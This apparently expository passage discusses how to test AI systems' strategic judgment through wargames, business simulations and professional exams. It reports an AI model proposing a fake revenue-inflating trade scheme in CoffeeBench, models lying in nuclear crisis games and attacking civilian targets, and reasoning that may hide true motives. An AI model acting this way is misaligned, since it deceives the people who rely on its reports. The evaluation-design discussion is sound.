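The controllers of Millennium Challenge refloated Blue's ships partly because thousands of troops were waiting to train. When AI systems play each other, no troops are waiting, so the organizers can accept one side's loss and start another game. They can also repeat a free-play game often enough to compare the players, which Captain Hanks's superiors could not do.

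The best-known early comparison of people and language models in a wargame gave players limited freedom. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it had misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. Their first-move choices had no effect on the second move. Three OpenAI models simulated teams of players in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration.

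GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by resemblance to experts would therefore have put the oldest and least capable one first. The game's designers deliberately gave it no best action, so researchers could use it to compare the models' choices with the experts', but not to judge whether either chose well. Those models are long out of date, but resemblance to experts would be just as poor a measure of strategic competence today.

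Lamparth and colleagues also told the models to simulate players with extreme characters, such as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in the choices. Anyone using one language model to play several kinds of enemy should therefore check that the enemies act differently.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave language models far more freedom. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. Before choosing, a model had to assess the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and state its confidence in the forecast. An assessor would want similar information from a human commander, but few commanders would agree to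 provide it for 300 turns.

A deadline appeared to reverse the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when the crisis was open-ended, but only a third when the scenario set a time limit. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. In games between the two, Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the effect is real, an army that chose a system based on a single exercise would have the wrong one for the other kind of crisis. But the evidence is weak, because each condition had only a few games and the scenarios differed in more than the deadline. A better test would run the same crisis many times with and without a time limit, and have each system play both powers.

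None of the models ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Strategic competence includes the ability to reach a settlement, so this could be a serious failing. It could also be a sensible response to a game in which every match ended with a winner. Testing whether models can settle requires a game in which both sides can do better by settling.

CoffeeBench allows such deals, and some were dishonest. When both roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that each could report more revenue. Several rival models accepted, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. An assessor who saw only revenue would have scored this as success. Sugiura and colleagues also measure net income, and when they value stock at the end of a run, they exclude prices from firms that both bought from and sold to each other, which removes most of the profit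 from the scheme. They wrote that rule in advance, unlike the controllers of Millennium Challenge.

An army testing an AI system would have to anticipate far more tricks than when testing a captain, because the system can search for flaws in a simulation for much longer. The army should also score the system's conduct separately from its success. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, did this by counting attacks on civilian targets in 90 simulated crises. All three models tested, which have since been superseded, made such attacks.

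Free play also needs an umpire. An AI judge is cheap, but Epstein found that when no fixed rules apply, it often changes its rulings on a second run. Chen and colleagues use fixed rules for almost every outcome in their simulation because a language model playing a supplier may reward promises that nobody could keep. Fixed rules are safer for comparing systems, with a panel to judge the few moves they don't cover.

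### Reviewing decisions that can be made again

In an after-action review, Captain Hanks could say that he regretted sending his armored vehicles to raid the enemy, but nobody could know what would have happened if he had kept them back. If an AI system had made the decision, the reviewer could replay the battle from the minute before the raid, fifty times with the raid and fifty times without it. Comparing the results would show how much the raid helped or hurt, regardless of how the original battle turned out. This works only if the opponent can be reset too, which rules out human opponents.

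In games small enough to solve, a reviewer can measure how much worse each decision was than the best available move, which is more informative than replaying the decision. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for more than 66,000 decisions. GPT-6 Astra's move was as good as the best available in 99.1 percent of its decisions. No such solution exists for a military campaign, or even for the hardest of these card games, so replaying a decision is usually the best a reviewer can do.

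Finding out why a system made a decision is harder. Many models write out their reasoning, but the text may omit the actual reason, just as a colonel's explanation might. Shadarevian and colleagues found that written reasoning about the opponent was not linked to better results, even in games where the opponent mattered most. They suggest that single deals leave too little room to learn about an opponent. Forecasts are easier to check than explanations, and Payne's games already include them. A tester could grade them with the Brier score, as in the forecasting tournaments.

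*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic course at NATS, the company that trains controllers for British airspace, to assess and improve AI agents. Developers can freely use about 30 practice exercises, but three half-hour exam exercises stay hidden from them. Instructors watch the agent control simulated traffic and write a report, and a certified assessor grades each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. This is not a test of strategic competence, because an air traffic controller has no opponent, but it follows the human practice more closely than any wargame does.

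The first two systems were Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon, which searches for efficient routes. Neither was a language model. In January 2025 Hawk failed all four areas and Falcon passed one. The assessor wrote that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always take account of the bigger picture. Hawk's developers changed its rules to make it spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August it passed every area except safety.

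The safety grades show that a good assessor can catch a bad decision even when the outcome is fine. Falcon kept all the aircraft far enough apart in every exercise, but it failed because in several situations it had not made sure they would stay apart if a pilot reacted slowly or the wind changed. A commander who leaves a valley unguarded also deserves to fail, even if the enemy never takes advantage of it.

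A human unit loses much of what it learned when its officers move on. An AI system has no such turnover, but it may keep nothing from a review unless someone stores the lesson in its notes or changes the system itself. After either change, developers should treat the system as new and repeat the whole test, using exercises that the feedback did not describe. Otherwise, a better result may only show that the system was fixed for the original exercises.

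### Exercises from assessment centers

Assessment centers for people are hard to run mainly because assessors are expensive and it is difficult to give every candidate the same experience. Pruitt did badly in a group discussion partly because of who else was in the room. When the candidate is an AI, every other participant can be software that behaves the same way each time.

Consistent role players still have to give a candidate something to respond to. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) tested a method in which one language model directs all the simulated teammates toward situations that call for a skill, such as resolving a conflict. The researchers tried it on simulated candidates whose skill levels they had set. The levels measured with directed teammates matched the set levels more closely than those measured with teammates who acted independently. The researchers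 developed the method to assess people, but a tester could also use it on AI systems, keeping in mind that the simulated candidates were almost too cooperative.

Assessors may also be able to rate machines about as consistently as they rate people. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors rate each of 19 recordings, a mix of human trainees and AI systems. The average correlation between two instructors was .59, and they rated the machines no less consistently than the people. If .59 is roughly the reliability of one instructor's rating, the average of three instructors' ratings would have a reliability of about .81. The exam left out communication and human factors, two of the six areas in which trainees must pass, and an AI staff officer would need to pass both. The software exchanged instructions with the simulator directly, so there was no radio communication to grade, and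 the researchers left human factors, such as resilience after mistakes, for later work.

Situational judgment tests are much cheaper. They describe a dilemma at work and ask what the candidate would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that they test judgment "at one remove," because the candidate picks a described action without having to carry it out. An AI system may be much better at picking actions than at carrying them out. Choosing "visit the customer with an offer" from a list is much easier than noticing a newspaper cutting in a pile of letters and negotiating with someone who may bluff.

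*Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six free chatbots in April 2026 on the practice version of a test that helps select British doctors for specialist training. The chatbots averaged 66 percent, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They earned 80 percent of the marks when they had to pick three suitable actions from a list, but 57 percent when they had to put actions in order. The ordering questions gave no credit for near misses, so part of that gap comes from the marking. The scores could reflect memory rather than judgment, because the official answers had been online since 2023, or luck, because each chatbot answered each question only once.

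Another risk is that a system gives the answer that sounds best. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) reports that language models taking a hiring questionnaire for software engineers chose the traits of a generic ideal worker and neglected what the particular company needed. People fake such questionnaires too. Tests that require action are harder to fake, because a system that claims to be a good listener still has to notice what the customer said.

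Writing new questions solves the problem of leaked answers, but the questions need checking. *Measure what Matters* (2025) describes situational judgment tests written for AI systems. A psychologist and a patrol officer rated a sample of the questions, and an AI judge rated all of them. Agreement between the human raters and the AI judge averaged about .63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but on some criteria it was no better than chance.

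One exercise isn't enough to assess an AI system, just as it isn't enough to assess a person. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) combines consulting cases, a supply-chain game and a project simulator, and no combination of model and software was reliable across all of them. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, differences in how well particular models suited particular games produced about a third as much variation as differences in the models' overall performance, or about two-thirds as much when the weakest model was excluded. This is similar to the exercise effect that psychologists found in people, so an army should report how a system did in each exercise and be slow to label the average "strategic thinking."

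### A track record with a real substitute

Researchers who study chief executives would like to run the same company through the same years under someone else. Because they can't, they have relied on cases in which a chief executive died suddenly. With AI systems, researchers can run the experiment by putting different systems through the same scenario.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight models each run one of eight identical companies in the same market for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought stock, advertised and bid for contracts without seeing each other's private records. It then replaced one model at a time with a scripted manager and reran the market, keeping the company and random seed the same while the other seven models adapted. The difference in results between the two runs is a version of wins above replacement, the baseball statistic Arsht used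 to rate Napoleon, except that here the scripted manager actually runs the company.

GPT-6 Astra earned about $116,000 more than the scripted manager in the same seat, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more. But the seven rivals together did about $350,000 better with Astra in the market than with the script, and about $221,000 worse with Sol. No company's accounts would show this effect on rivals. Effects on others matter in an army too, because a brigade commander can win her own battle by taking artillery that the neighboring brigade needed.

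Each model had 24 results, but these came from only three random seeds, with nearly the same rivals each time, so they are closer to replays of three positions than to 24 independent contests. When Yan and colleagues repeated all the markets for one seed twice, the average over the repeats preserved the ranking, but some models swapped places in individual runs, and Qwen 3.8 Max switched between profit and loss. Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were reasonably stable.

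*FM-Bench* (2026) puts a model in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances, and the company survived all 132 months in only 16 percent of runs. Several simulations of this kind compare models with a scripted manager, but their results mostly disagree.

| Simulation | Models compared with a scripted manager |
|---|---|
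| Software startup, 500 days (Chen and colleagues) | None did better |
| Coffee roaster, 90 days (Sugiura and colleagues) | Five of eight earned more |
| One of eight rival companies, 500 days (Yan and colleagues) | Three of eight earned more |
| Football club, 20 years (*FM-Bench*) | All models finished, while scripts failed in 7 of 9 runs |

Both the models and the scripts differed between these tests. Yan and colleagues chose their scripts after a search through 75 simulated worlds, while the football scripts played blind. "Better than a substitute" therefore means little without a description of the substitute. For an army, the most useful comparison would be with the officer or staff who would otherwise do the job, working in the same simulation with the same information.

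A simulated track record also has to come from a simulation that resembles the real world. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism and ease of scoring. Real markets have hidden information and no single right course, while simpler simulated ones are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult. Similarly, an army can simulate 500 days in an afternoon, but it can't be sure that a real enemy will behave like the simulated one.

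### Whether a test for people means the same thing for AI

The most serious objection, even to a perfectly run test, is that its scores may not predict for AI systems what they predict for people. Psychologists trust a test because people's scores correlate with other things, such as later performance. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81 percent on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56 percent for people. That result is not enough to conclude that the models would have handled Pruitt's angry driver better than most managers.

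The same score on an in-basket exercise can mean different things for a person and a language model. People find the exercise hard because they have limited memory and only 90 minutes to work through 20 items. Someone who connects a resignation, a newspaper cutting and a customer's letter has probably judged well what to pay attention to. A language model can take in all 20 items at once, so making the same connection may show little more than thorough reading. The evidence that assessment centers have modest validity comes entirely from studies of people, so it doesn't show that they are valid for language models.

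A test is valid only for a particular use, as Sireci and Benítez argue, so testers have to collect the evidence again with AI systems as the subjects. In one respect this is easier than with people, because testers don't have to wait 20 years to see who is promoted to vice-president. Shadarevian and colleagues used the 50 card games to predict how ten models would do in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The rank correlation was .95, and it was .90 after they allowed for the models' scores on LMArena, a public ranking of general chatbot quality. The card games therefore apparently measured something more specific than general quality.

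That is better evidence of predictive validity than most armies have for how they assess colonels, but it is limited. With only ten models, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .34 to 1. The same software generated both the old and new games, and a short negotiation between two programs is very different from a military campaign. Contests do have one advantage over questionnaires for assessing AI systems. Interpreting a win against an opponent who is also trying to win requires no theory about human minds, so the result is easier to apply to AI than an emotional intelligence score.

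The remaining step is to compare test scores with results in real work. An army could have AI systems draft plans for its staff exercises, have experienced officers rate the plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and check whether the systems with higher test scores wrote better plans. The army could keep using the same test as new versions replaced old ones. If the scores had predicted how well twenty earlier versions planned, the army would have some reason to trust the score of the twenty-first, unless that version was built very differently or its developers had trained it on the test.
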